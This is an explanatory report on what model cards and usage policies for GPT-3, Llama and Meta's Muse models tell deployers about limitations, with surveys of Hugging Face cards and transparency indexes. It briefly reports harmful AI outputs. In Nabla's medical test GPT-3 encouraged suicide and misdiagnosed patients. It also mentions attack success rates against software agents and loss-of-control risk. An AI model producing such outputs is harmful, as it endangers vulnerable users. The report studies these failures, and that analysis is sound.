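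Brown and colleagues call their bias analysis preliminary and say it doesn't capture every bias even in the three areas they chose. Deployers could learn from the tests where to look for bias, but not what error rate to expect in a product.

The paper's results on ordinary tasks include some clearer warnings. With one or even several worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, or whether one sentence implies another. The second result should have deterred any company that wanted to use the model to check whether a summary followed from a report, or whether a policy covered a claim. Brown and colleagues note that these failures are striking given the model's strong performance on other tasks, so a deployer could not have guessed them from its average score.

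"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports a weakness in OpenAI's tests of GPT-3. Some test questions had appeared on web pages in the training data, so the model might have remembered the answers. OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug let many through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, OpenAI flagged 29% of the questions as possibly contaminated, and GPT-3 scored three percentage points lower on the rest. OpenAI suspected that the flagged questions were easier but couldn't prove it, and marked the result with an asterisk. It withheld the scores for several other tests because the overlap was almost complete. This disclosure is unusually good because deployers can see which of OpenAI's figures to distrust.

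### Warnings without figures

Some of the specific warnings in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" are based on informal observation. The paper reports that GPT-3 did well on PIQA but seemed to have trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" It doesn't report how often GPT-3 got such questions wrong. The example is still more useful to a deployer than the statement that the model has no experience of the physical world, because someone planning a cooking assistant can think of 50 similar questions and try them in an afternoon. The paper also promises the release of 500 uncurated samples of GPT-3's writing, which would let deployers judge for themselves how often it lost coherence.

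Other limitations in the paper matter mainly to researchers. Brown and colleagues discuss whether a model that reads text in both directions would do better, whether predicting the next word is the right training goal, and whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognises tasks it met in training. More practically for deployers, they also note that a model of this size was expensive and inconvenient to run.

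Readers could sometimes derive a practical rule from a general statement about GPT-3's limitations. Brown and colleagues write that the model's decisions are hard to interpret and that its performance varies more than people's does. Last Week in AI's *The Inherent Limitations of GPT-3* concludes from this that nobody should use the model where even one wrong output in a hundred is unacceptable. The advice is sensible, but the one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, and Brown and colleagues give no general error rate to replace it.

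The most serious gap is that neither the paper's limitations section nor the 2022 list repeats the GPT-2 card's warning that the model can't tell fact from fiction. Brown and colleagues mention that GPT-3 contradicts itself, and they discuss people who might use it to spread misinformation on purpose, but they don't list false answers to honest questions as a limitation. *TruthfulQA* (2021), published a year after the GPT-3 card, measured this problem with questions in 38 categories that invite common misconceptions. Downes reports in *How truthful is GPT-3?* that the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and that the largest models were generally the least truthful. A deployer who assumed that a bigger model would be more accurate would have been wrong about such questions.

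### Nabla's test of GPT-3 in medicine

In October 2020, an engineer, a doctor and a product manager at Nabla, a French health technology company, tried GPT-3 on six healthcare tasks and published the results. *Doctor GPT-3* (Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire) begins with the warning in OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3. The guidelines put healthcare "in the high stakes category" because people make life-or-death decisions based on medical information, and they listed diagnosis as an "unsupported use". The Next Web (2020) repeated the warning when it reported the test on October 28.

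The warning appeared in the rules on permitted uses, not in the model card's list of limitations. It was clear enough to stop a cautious company from building a diagnostic tool. But the stated reason, that mistakes in medicine can cause serious harm, would apply to any model that makes mistakes. Nabla could not learn from it which mistakes GPT-3 made, or whether the model was good enough for office work in a clinic.

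Riera and colleagues ranked their tasks from the least to the most medically sensitive, and GPT-3 had trouble from the start. It seemed able to book appointments, but it offered 7pm to a patient who had mentioned a constraint at 6pm a few messages earlier. They then gave it a four-page table of insurance benefits that listed $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI scan. It found the price of the X-ray but couldn't add up the charges for several examinations. Brown and colleagues had listed three-digit arithmetic among GPT-3's strengths, so a deployer who relied on the paper would have had reason to expect better, but adding numbers is evidently harder when the model must first find them in a document.

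GPT-3 did worse on more sensitive tasks. In a trial of mental health support, it told a simulated patient that suicide was a good idea. Its summaries of medical documents were dangerously oversimplified and confused causes with consequences. When the team described a girl's symptoms, it ignored her fever, which pointed to a sinus infection, and mentioned a rash she didn't have. In another case it missed a blood clot in the lung. Riera and colleagues worried most about answers that were wrong but well written, because a tired emergency doctor could take them for sound advice and had no reference to check them against.

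Nabla's engineers also found that rewording a question could produce a very different answer. At a high "temperature", a setting that makes the output more random, the model gave two opposite answers to one question, while at zero it always gave the same one. Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 could contradict itself, but Nabla's engineers learned that a high temperature made this worse, and deployers can change that setting.

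The test is limited because Riera and colleagues show only one or two exchanges for most tasks, chose them themselves and give no error rates. A different prompt might have fixed the appointment error, and a hundred attempts might have shown that the insurance mistake was rare. But some of the failures are decisive even if they are rare. No responsible company would let the model talk to patients unsupervised after a single reply encouraging suicide.

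Nabla concluded that, "As warned by OpenAI", GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help in healthcare, except perhaps by chatting with exhausted doctors. The test supported OpenAI's warning about diagnosis. It also showed, as the warning had not, that simpler jobs were unsafe to hand over, and a company following OpenAI's rules would have been most likely to try those jobs. It's hard to say how much the warning influenced Nabla, since its own results would have been enough to put it off. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm from AI, lists the test under October 27, 2020, with no deployer, and later downgraded it from an incident to an issue.

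### More pages on risk, fewer on training

OpenAI wrote much more about limitations in later documents. Xu and Mustafaraj count about one and a half pages on limitations in the GPT-3 paper, or 3.6% of its length. For GPT-4, released in 2023, they count 17 pages on safety challenges, or 36.2% of the report. The comparison exaggerates the growth somewhat, because those 17 pages also cover harm to society, which the GPT-3 paper discusses in a separate section of about five pages. With that section included, the GPT-3 total is roughly six and a half pages.

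Xu and Mustafaraj judge that the content improved too. OpenAI tied GPT-4's weaknesses to what happens when people use the model, for example that it could be misleadingly confident, or that users might rely on it too much as it became more accurate. For GPT-3, OpenAI had suggested ways to reduce bias but had not reported using any. For GPT-4, it described training the model to refuse some requests and to invent fewer facts, and gave before-and-after results from which a deployer could see how much of a problem remained. Xu and Mustafaraj acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, and point out that OpenAI's discussion of harm was still mostly theoretical, with little evidence from products in use.

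Over the same period, OpenAI stopped describing how it made its models. It had published GPT-3's size, its data sources and the amount of computing used to train it. The GPT-4 report came with an early system card, but OpenAI withheld almost everything about the model's training data, size and energy use, citing competition and safety. Deployers who know that a model learned mostly from English web pages can predict weaknesses that its maker never tested. If they know what the training data contained, they can also judge whether a test score reflects memorized answers. Without these details, OpenAI's deployers depended more after 2023 on what the company chose to test and report.

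### The review before launch

OpenAI reviewed each GPT-3 product before customers could use it, so the model's vague card was not the only safeguard. Xu and Mustafaraj report that the 2020 card described a review in several steps, from a deployer's first access to checks after launch. In a 2021 post about products built on GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that it approved only responsible uses and required precautions such as limits on how fast people could send requests, checks on users' identity, or a human in the loop. A deployer who had misread the documents could expect somebody at OpenAI to notice.

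Through the review, OpenAI also learned how deployers meant to use the model, which model card writers seldom know. In an account of its first years of selling access, OpenAI mentions working with a few customers to find out when it could safely allow the model to write long texts. Writing long texts was one of the weaknesses listed in 2020, and OpenAI investigated it with deployers it affected.

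The drawback for deployers was that they could not be sure in advance whether OpenAI would allow a product. Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, a chapter of a handbook for people building on GPT-3, advised that the only sure way to find out was to submit it. The changelog in *Usage policies* (2026) shows that OpenAI's written rules became more detailed in early 2021. In February OpenAI clarified a ban on tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements for particular uses. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for access to the API but continued to review products, SiliconANGLE (2021) reported.

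On October 25, 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring approval before launch. Deployers could now launch as soon as they had submitted their product, provided it followed the rules. In the OpenAI forum discussion *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer called the new arrangement "a sort of self-assessment" and observed that the app's owner was now responsible for whatever went wrong. On November 9, OpenAI dropped the requirement to register products and said it would look for violations with both automated and manual methods. Xu and Mustafaraj could find little about how accurate the automated methods were or how much of the work people did.

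The change made the written warnings more important, but OpenAI didn't revise the GPT-3 card to reflect it. The *GPT-3* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that OpenAI last changed the files published with the model on September 18, 2020, and has since archived them. Anyone who consulted the card after 2022 would have read about a review that no longer took place.

OpenAI's current policies, in effect since November 20, 2026, still require approval for some customers, such as those in national security and those that resell direct access to its models. An ordinary company that builds the models into its product doesn't need approval. The rules are much more specific than "societal harm". They forbid automating high-stakes medical or insurance decisions without human review, and they forbid tools that give personal advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional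 is suitably involved. A company with Nabla's idea would now have to apply those rules to its own product, though OpenAI could still cut off its access if it got them wrong. Meta's deployers download Llama and run it themselves, so they depend more on the model card.

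## What the Llama model cards told deployers

Llama is a family of open-weight language models that Meta began to release in February 2023. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes it as an attempt to stand apart from rivals that sold only controlled access to their best models. Meta published a card for each generation up to Llama 4, in April 2025. Over those two years the cards became much clearer about which languages the models could handle. Their main advice hardly changed. They said that deployers, whom they call "developers", should test the model for their own application because nobody can predict everything it will write.

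### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta made the first Llama model, which it spelled LLaMA, for researchers. The licence ruled out commercial use, and in the card Meta advised against building applications on the model without first assessing and reducing the risks. Meta explained that it had not trained LLaMA with human feedback, so the model could produce toxic text, false information or unhelpful answers.

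The LLaMA card kept most of the headings that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Under "factors", Meta listed language as one of the most important. The training data included 20 languages but was mostly English, so Meta expected worse results in other languages and probably in some dialects. Meta also published results by category from a bias test made up of sentence pairs, in which one sentence fits a stereotype better than the other. A model with no preference would favour the stereotyped sentence half the time. LLaMA favoured it 66.6% of the time overall, with rates of 57% for race and 81% for sexual orientation.

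Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed commercial use. On Hugging Face, the card appears below Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, which deployers must accept before downloading the model. Meta intended the chat versions for use as assistants and the pretrained versions as a starting point for other tasks. It listed three uses as out of scope: illegal uses, uses that break Meta's terms, and use in any language other than English. The first two exclusions would be the same for any model.

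The card also has figures on two weaknesses. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the largest chat model gave true and informative answers to 64% of the questions, compared with 50% for the pretrained version of the same size. On ToxiGen, 24.6% of the pretrained version's completions were toxic, compared with 0.01% of the chat version's. A deployer could conclude that the chat version was much safer for talking to customers but would still repeat misconceptions. Anyone upgrading from the largest LLaMA, which had scored 21.8% on ToxiGen, could also see that the new pretrained model produced toxic text slightly more often.

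These figures are more useful than the card's limitation section, which is little more than a paragraph. Meta writes that it tested Llama 2 only in English and could not have covered every situation. It warns that the model's "potential outputs cannot be predicted in advance" and that some may be inaccurate, biased or otherwise objectionable, so deployers should test and tune the model for safety in their own application. Apart from the point about English, the paragraph could describe any language model, as Meta acknowledges with the phrase "as with all LLMs".

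Meta still supported only English in Llama 3, released in April 2024, but it now said that deployers could fine-tune the model for other languages if they followed its terms. It removed the TruthfulQA and ToxiGen scores from the card and added a long section on safety, which named some severe risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, cyberattacks, and harm to children. Meta described its tests for these risks, mostly without giving scores. The tests matter a great deal to the public because anyone can download the model, but a company using it to answer questions about deliveries would have learned more from the two scores that Meta removed.

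Llama 3.1, released three months later, brought the biggest improvement for deployers outside the English-speaking world. Meta named eight supported languages (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai) and reported scores on a translated exam-style test for each of the seven new ones. The smallest model scored about 69% in English, 62% in Spanish and 50% in Thai, while the largest scored about 87%, 85% and 78%. Deployers could see that the smallest model was much weaker in Thai than in Spanish and that a larger model narrowed the gap.

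Meta raised the number of supported languages to twelve with Llama 4, according to a summary of the card by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes to technology companies' terms. Llama 4 also accepts images, and Meta treats using more than five at a time as out of scope. A deployer who goes beyond either limit is responsible for making the product safe. Clear limits like these are easy to build into software. An insurer's claims app, for example, could block a sixth photograph of a damaged car.

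ConductAtlas also points out that Meta ran all its reported tests on the full-precision models, but supplied "quantized" versions too, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A deployer who uses a quantized version doesn't know how far the scores apply to it.

### After the download

Testing by deployers matters more for Llama than it did for GPT-3, because Meta can't review products before launch or close accounts as OpenAI could. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company can't see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless someone publishes them or sends them to Meta.

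Meta can't recall a faulty model. A company that hosts its own model can correct a fault for every customer at once, but a downloaded copy stays as it was until the deployer replaces it. When people asked why they could no longer download the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Meta pointed them to Llama 3.3 as a replacement, but anyone who had saved the older model could keep running it. The Llama 2 licence lets Meta end the agreement if a deployer breaks it, and the deployer must then delete the model. But Meta first has to find out about the breach, then rely on the deployer to comply or a court to intervene.

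Some users never agree to any terms. About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone posted a link to its parameters on a public forum, so people Meta had not approved could download them.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's policy forbade military uses, and the company told Reuters that this one was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to enforce the ban. The case came to light because the researchers had published a paper about their work, so Meta would probably find it much harder to learn of a breach by somebody who kept quiet. Within days of the report, Meta made an exception to the ban for American national security agencies.

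### Who is responsible for what

By the time of Llama 3.1, deployers had four documents from Meta to read, and only two of them were binding.

| Document | What the deployer gets from it | What happens if the deployer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Test results, supported languages, and advice to test for the application | No breach of contract, but the product may fail in ways that Meta had warned about |
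| Responsible Use Guide | Advice on assessing risks, further training, filters and monitoring | No breach of contract |
| Licence | The right to use and change the model, at the deployer's own risk | Meta can end the licence |
| Acceptable use policy | A list of forbidden uses | A breach of the licence, which includes the policy |

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) is the most practical of these. It divides the work of building a product into four stages: choosing a use, training the model further for it, adding safeguards around the model, and giving users ways to understand and report what it does. Deployers are responsible for assessing the risks of the use they choose, which Meta says "puts the developer in the driver seat". Meta supplies some safeguards, such as Llama Guard, a separate model that screens what users type and what the main model answers.

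Meta has a reasonable argument for leaving many decisions to deployers. A filter strict enough to stop every request for help with a scam will also block some people who want to protect themselves from identity theft, and the right balance depends on the product. The same word can be sexually suggestive in one setting and an ordinary medical term in another. Meta doesn't see the product or its users, so it can't choose the right filter for everybody. The argument is weaker for faults that come from the training data, because deployers can't inspect the data and can only test the model for the resulting faults.

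The licence puts the risk on deployers in much blunter terms. For Llama 2, Meta makes them "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the model. Meta also excludes its liability for lost profits and indirect damages, even if someone has warned it that they could occur, and deployers promise to protect it from other people's claims. If an assistant built on Llama 2 told a customer that a damaged heater was safe, and the customer was burned and sued both companies, the deployer would have to cover Meta's losses from the claim as well as its own, as far as the law allows.

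Meta describes the uses it forbids more specifically than what the model does badly. The Llama 2 policy prohibits, for example, operating critical infrastructure and practising medicine or law without a licence. The limitations section of the Llama 2 card has no example as clear as the one Meta's FAQ gives for the infrastructure rule: an electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but may use it for work unrelated to running the grid.

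Under the policy, deployers also must not "Fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". This obliges them to pass warnings on, and it gives the card some contractual weight, since a deployer who has accepted the licence can hardly deny knowing that the model may give inaccurate or biased answers. But the clause covers only known dangers, so a deployer who skips the recommended tests has less to disclose than one who does them thoroughly. Meta also doesn't define "appropriately", so small print under the chat window might be enough. End users have no contract with Meta, so if a deployer hides a danger from them, Meta would have to enforce the clause, even though it can't observe the deployer's product.

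### A customer service assistant in Spanish

A furniture retailer might want an assistant to answer customers' questions in Spanish about deliveries, returns and guarantees. The table shows how much of the information the retailer would need is in each card.

| Card | What the retailer learns | What it must find out itself |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | The model is for research only, and probably does worse outside English | Nothing, because it needs a different model |
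| Llama 2, July 2023 | Spanish is out of scope, and Meta tested only in English | Whether the assistant understands customers, answers correctly and stays polite in Spanish |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Spanish is out of scope, but the retailer may fine-tune the model for it | The same, and whether the fine-tuning has caused new faults |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Meta supports Spanish, and exam scores are a few points lower than in English | How well the assistant answers questions about furniture and copes with regional Spanish |
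| Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta supports Spanish, and has tested up to five pictures at a time | The same, and whether a compressed version works as well |

The retailer could easily make the mistake of using Llama 2 in Spanish, because a manager who tried ten questions might well be satisfied with the answers. According to Meta's research paper, Spanish made up 0.13% of the training text and English almost 90%. But Meta trained the model on two trillion tokens, or pieces of words, so even that share is more than two billion tokens, enough for the model to write plausible Spanish. Meta warns in its guide that a model may seem to support a language although nobody has properly tested its safety in it. The use policy doesn't mention languages, so the retailer would not be breaking its contract, and only the warning in the card might stop it.

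With Llama 3.1 the retailer at least knows Meta tested the model in Spanish. But the retailer can't tell from an exam score whether the assistant will promise a refund the company doesn't offer, or understand an Argentine customer as well as a Spanish one. Meta advises deployers to test extensively for cultural references and values, and to make sure their filters work in every language people use where the product is available.

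The retailer's location also matters for Llama 4. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds the rights to multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, from companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union. A retailer in Mexico City could therefore build its assistant on Llama 4, but one in Madrid could not, even though the model supports Spanish. According to Meta, the Mexican company could also offer the assistant to customers in Spain. A deployer who chose a model from the cards alone could easily miss this restriction.

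### What testing costs

Whichever of these models it uses, the retailer has to test the assistant itself, and the cost depends on how rare it needs failures to be. Suppose it expects 50,000 conversations a year. Its staff read 300 trial conversations and find no serious mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

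(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the assistant fails in less than about 1% of conversations. At 50,000 conversations a year, that could still mean up to 500 failures. When no trial fails, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so the retailer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%, which would still allow 50 failures a year. If staff take two minutes to check each conversation, 300 trials take ten hours and 3,000 take a hundred.

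The retailer will probably need more than 300 trials. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the retailer wants a 1% limit for customers in Mexico, Argentina and Spain separately, it needs 300 conversations from each country. The trials also have to resemble real conversations, and questions made up by staff are likely to be clearer and better spelt than customers' own. The retailer has to repeat the trials after any fine-tuning or change of model.

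A shop with five employees may not be able to pay for the hundred hours of checking that a large retailer can. Many deployers also pay for similar tests of the same model. Meta could save them some of this work by publishing results for a few common uses, such as customer service, in each supported language. Deployers would still need to test their own products, but they would know which models to rule out first and where to look for problems.

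### What Meta has released since Llama 4

In April 2026 Meta began a new family of models called Muse with the proprietary Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a "clean break" from Llama. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a safety report and an updated safety framework alongside Muse Spark.

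Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* deals first with catastrophic risks (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model), then with other content and behaviour issues. Meta judged the remaining catastrophic risk acceptable for the model's use within Meta AI, its own assistant, but a deployer can't assume that this judgement holds for a product with different safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), version 1.1 reached the company's "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every area.

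Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters that runs on a powerful home computer. The card for its compressed versions, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives deployers a figure for the accuracy lost to compression, which the Llama 4 card lacked. Across 15 tests, Meta measured an average loss of 0.2% for the larger version and 1.0% for the smaller.

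It also compared Muse Glimmer's safety with that of two rival models of similar size. In a test on software agents, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma4-31B and 40.3% against Qwen3.6-27B. In a privacy test, Muse Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. A retailer that planned to let its assistant read customers' emails and issue refunds could use these figures to choose a model. The figures are also a good reason to follow Meta's advice to have a person confirm any action that the assistant can't undo.

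As with Llama 2, Meta reports these results outside the limitations section, where it again warns of inaccurate, biased or objectionable answers. One of the card's most useful warnings is in the installation notes, under a heading about things that will otherwise waste an hour of the reader's time. If Muse Glimmer runs out of space while working on a request, it returns neither an answer nor an error message. Someone running 300 trials could count these blanks as wrong answers and reject the model because of a setting that takes a minute to change.

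The new card is less helpful about languages than the Llama 3.1 card. Meta writes that it trained Muse Glimmer on data from more than 100 languages and that performance may be worse outside "the strongly supported set", but doesn't name the languages in that set. The retailer can guess that Spanish is one of them. Meta tells deployers to test the model for their application and in the languages they plan to use.

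Muse Glimmer's licence is also looser than Llama's. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0 and mentions a separate usage policy in the card, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the policy is harder to enforce than Llama's.

On October 15, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger open-weight model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). In November it added Muse Ember, which it recommends for repetitive work such as routing and extracting information (Meta, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026).

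Muse Spark Open has its own licence, with some commercial restrictions. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and reported that the model met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Deployers can train the model further, and on the day of the release PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for doing so. Deployers who retrain it will have to check whether the safeguards still work. Meta published detailed safety results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon", so the first companies to download the model had to decide whether to deploy it without seeing that report.

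## How complete and specific limitation sections are

Limitation sections can inform deployers only if developers write them and describe specific failures. OpenAI and Meta did this in places for GPT-3 and Llama, but both are large companies with staff to test models and write up the results. Most model publishers write no limitation section.

### Hugging Face in 2022

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022 (42.8%, although the paper prints 44.2%). Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so a deployer who picked a popular model could expect it to have a card. Liang and colleagues then used keyword searches to see which sections each card's author had filled in.

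| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |
| Average length of the card | 191 words | 521 words |

About 5,600 of the 75,000 models, or one in 13, came with a limitation section. The most downloaded models were more likely to have one, but 61 of the top 100 did not. These counts are approximate because a keyword search can miss a weakness that the maker describes under another heading, as Meta did with Llama 2's toxicity scores. The search also counts a section of one vague sentence the same as a detailed one.

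Model cards probably describe training more often than limitations because a maker already has the training settings in a file and can paste them into the card, while someone has to look for the limitations. Some tools that train a model also write part of its card, and 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact matched the templates of two such tools. Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with a limitation section was falling over time, while the share that described training was rising.

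Among the 1,000 most downloaded models, limitation sections averaged about 150 words. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in such sections by topic. Across all cards, 30.1% of the sections discussed limits of the training data, such as bias or poor coverage, and 27.2% discussed limits of the model. Some of these entries give deployers what they need. For example, if a card states a maximum input of 1,024 tokens, an insurance company can work out that the longest complaints it receives won't fit. Disclaimers, such as that a model is "not intended for production", appeared in 11.6% of the sections. The three shares add up to 69%, so at least 31% of the sections covered none of these topics.

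Liang and colleagues counted every limitation section that contains a disclaimer, so it's hard to say how often a section is only a disclaimer. Across all cards, the share can't be more than 11.6%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitation sections had a disclaimer, and some of those may have had little else. Popular models have more users who might misuse them, which is a fair reason to add a disclaimer. Disclaimers can also be useful. If the maker of a medical model writes that nobody should use it for diagnosis, a clinic can rule out that use, even if it doesn't learn which illnesses the model misses.

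The evaluation sections seldom supplied what the limitation sections left out. Makers tended to report one score for a whole test set, so the insurance company would not have found separate results for people writing in their second language. The sections on uses didn't help much either, since only 8.1% of them mentioned any misuse or out-of-scope use.

### Copied warnings

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed a July 2024 snapshot of about 450,000 Hugging Face model cards and found that 14%, or about 64,000, mentioned risks. The two teams may not have counted the same things, so the drop from 17.4% may mean little, though it fits the decline that Liang and colleagues saw.

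Rao and colleagues also found that 96% of these cards had risk text identical to one of 2,672 originals. Each original therefore had about 23 copies on average, and only one card in 170 had risk text of its own. Even that share may be too high, since a copy with a few changed words would not match its source exactly.

Much of this copying probably happens when people fine-tune somebody else's model. On Hugging Face, the card is a file in the same folder as the model's parameters. Suppose an engineer downloads a chat model whose card describes its weaknesses, fine-tunes it on German insurance letters and uploads the result. The upload includes the old card unless the engineer replaces it. Somebody else may then compress the German version to fit a smaller computer and upload that with the same card.

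Whether the inherited warning is still true depends on what changed. Compression alone leaves most of it accurate, though the test scores may have dropped a little. The German fine-tuning makes more of it inaccurate. If the original maker wrote that the model works well only in English, a German insurer may reject a model that would have suited it. The error is more serious if the maker wrote that the model refuses most requests for dangerous advice, because fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken its training to refuse them. The toxic fine-tuned models in the industry study that Tang and colleagues cite show how large such changes can be. The old card also can't mention any fault that the German letters introduced.

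Some fine-tuners handle this more honestly. Liang and colleagues quote one who built a model on BERT, a language model from Google, and warned that it "may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". A deployer who reads this at least knows where the warning came from and that nobody has checked it. A fine-tuner with no time for tests could do the same in one sentence by naming the version that the original maker tested.

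### Scoring the largest companies

A company choosing a paid service from a large maker, unlike one browsing Hugging Face, will mostly read documents written by a handful of firms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 such firms on 100 yes-or-no questions about each firm's most important model. Of these, 34 covered what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use and what the firm does when something goes wrong. Each satisfactory disclosure earned one point. Two researchers scored every answer separately and then settled their differences, which arose in 138 of 1,300 cases. The firms could then reply, and their corrections and extra disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points.

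The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. These changes partly reflect how the Index was compiled, so they don't show that firms became much more open and then lost most of that gain. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting firms submit information they had never published. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made others stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a firm could earn a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 list also includes firms new to the Index, such as xAI, the maker of Grok, which scored 14.

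Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm that scored well overall, gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Only seven firms prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before.

Of the six firms that appear in all three editions, Meta had the highest score in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that its score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which lists the reasons for each point on Llama 4, makes the result look slightly less damning. Meta published the 7.38 million hours of chip time it used for training, but got no point because the question asked for the number of calculations, which an engineer could estimate from the hours. Meta also scored zero for the mix of languages in its training text, because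 it didn't give each language's share. It had published those shares for Llama 2, so the furniture retailer could find out how little of that model's training text was Spanish, but it can't do the same for Llama 4.

The Index is less informative about limitations than it used to be. Earlier editions had separate questions on limitations, but Wan and colleagues have merged these with risks and trustworthiness under the heading of risks. The answers still show what firms prefer to disclose.

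| What the firm discloses | Firms out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Permitted and forbidden uses | 13 |
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| The kinds of risk it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

Every firm tells deployers what they may not do, but fewer than a third report at release what the model does badly in risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that firms publish capability scores because these attract customers, and withhold risk results because these could help someone sue. Terms of use, by contrast, can help a firm defend itself in court. This pattern fits the view that disclosure mostly protects makers, though an incentive doesn't prove a motive. The zero in the last row is also a step back from 2020, when OpenAI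 flagged the GPT-3 scores it thought overlap might have inflated.

Firms that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, and the next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, also focus on business customers. This is some evidence for the more hopeful view, since a maker whose customers build products has a reason to answer their questions. But one company declined to take part, saying this type of transparency isn't appropriate for firms that serve businesses.

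### The same information under 97 names

Even when the information exists, deployers can have trouble finding it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documents for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards and counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them. Anyone comparing ten models has to read each card in full, because they can't reliably search by heading. The variation in names also casts some doubt on surveys that rely on keywords.

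Mamirov and colleagues recorded whether each of the 100 Hugging Face cards covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards described the model's design and its test scores, and about 60% named out-of-scope uses. The cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. These cards were clearly more complete than most, so the results are weak evidence of whether the average card had improved since 2022. They do suggest that a "limitations" heading is a poor indication of how much detail the section contains.

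Mamirov and colleagues also built a scoring system that costs less than six cents a model. It searches the web for documents, and three language models then vote on how complete the information is. They applied it to 50 models, each scored out of 100 points. A full account of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, was worth four points per model, and the 50 models together lost 124 of the 200 available. Most deployers would want to know about hallucinations more than any other weakness. Yet the system has no category for limitations as such, and it gives chemical, biological and nuclear weapons more weight than hallucinations.

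The overall scores call for some caution. The *AI Transparency Atlas* gives xAI about 80%, while the Transparency Index gives it 14 out of 100. The two teams looked at different versions of Grok and asked different questions, and the Index puts a third of its weight on training data and other resources. Automated scoring may also explain part of the difference. Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent in their search, and it often found disclosures that people had missed. But it also returned text that only looked relevant, so they had people check everything it found.

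### Cards that arrive late or not at all

A card is most useful before a deployer has chosen a model, but makers don't always have it ready by then. Nine of the 13 firms in the Transparency Index, including Google and Meta, got no point for testing risks before release and publishing the results with the model. Releasing a model without its full evaluation report is common, and Meta did so with Muse Spark Open in October 2026.

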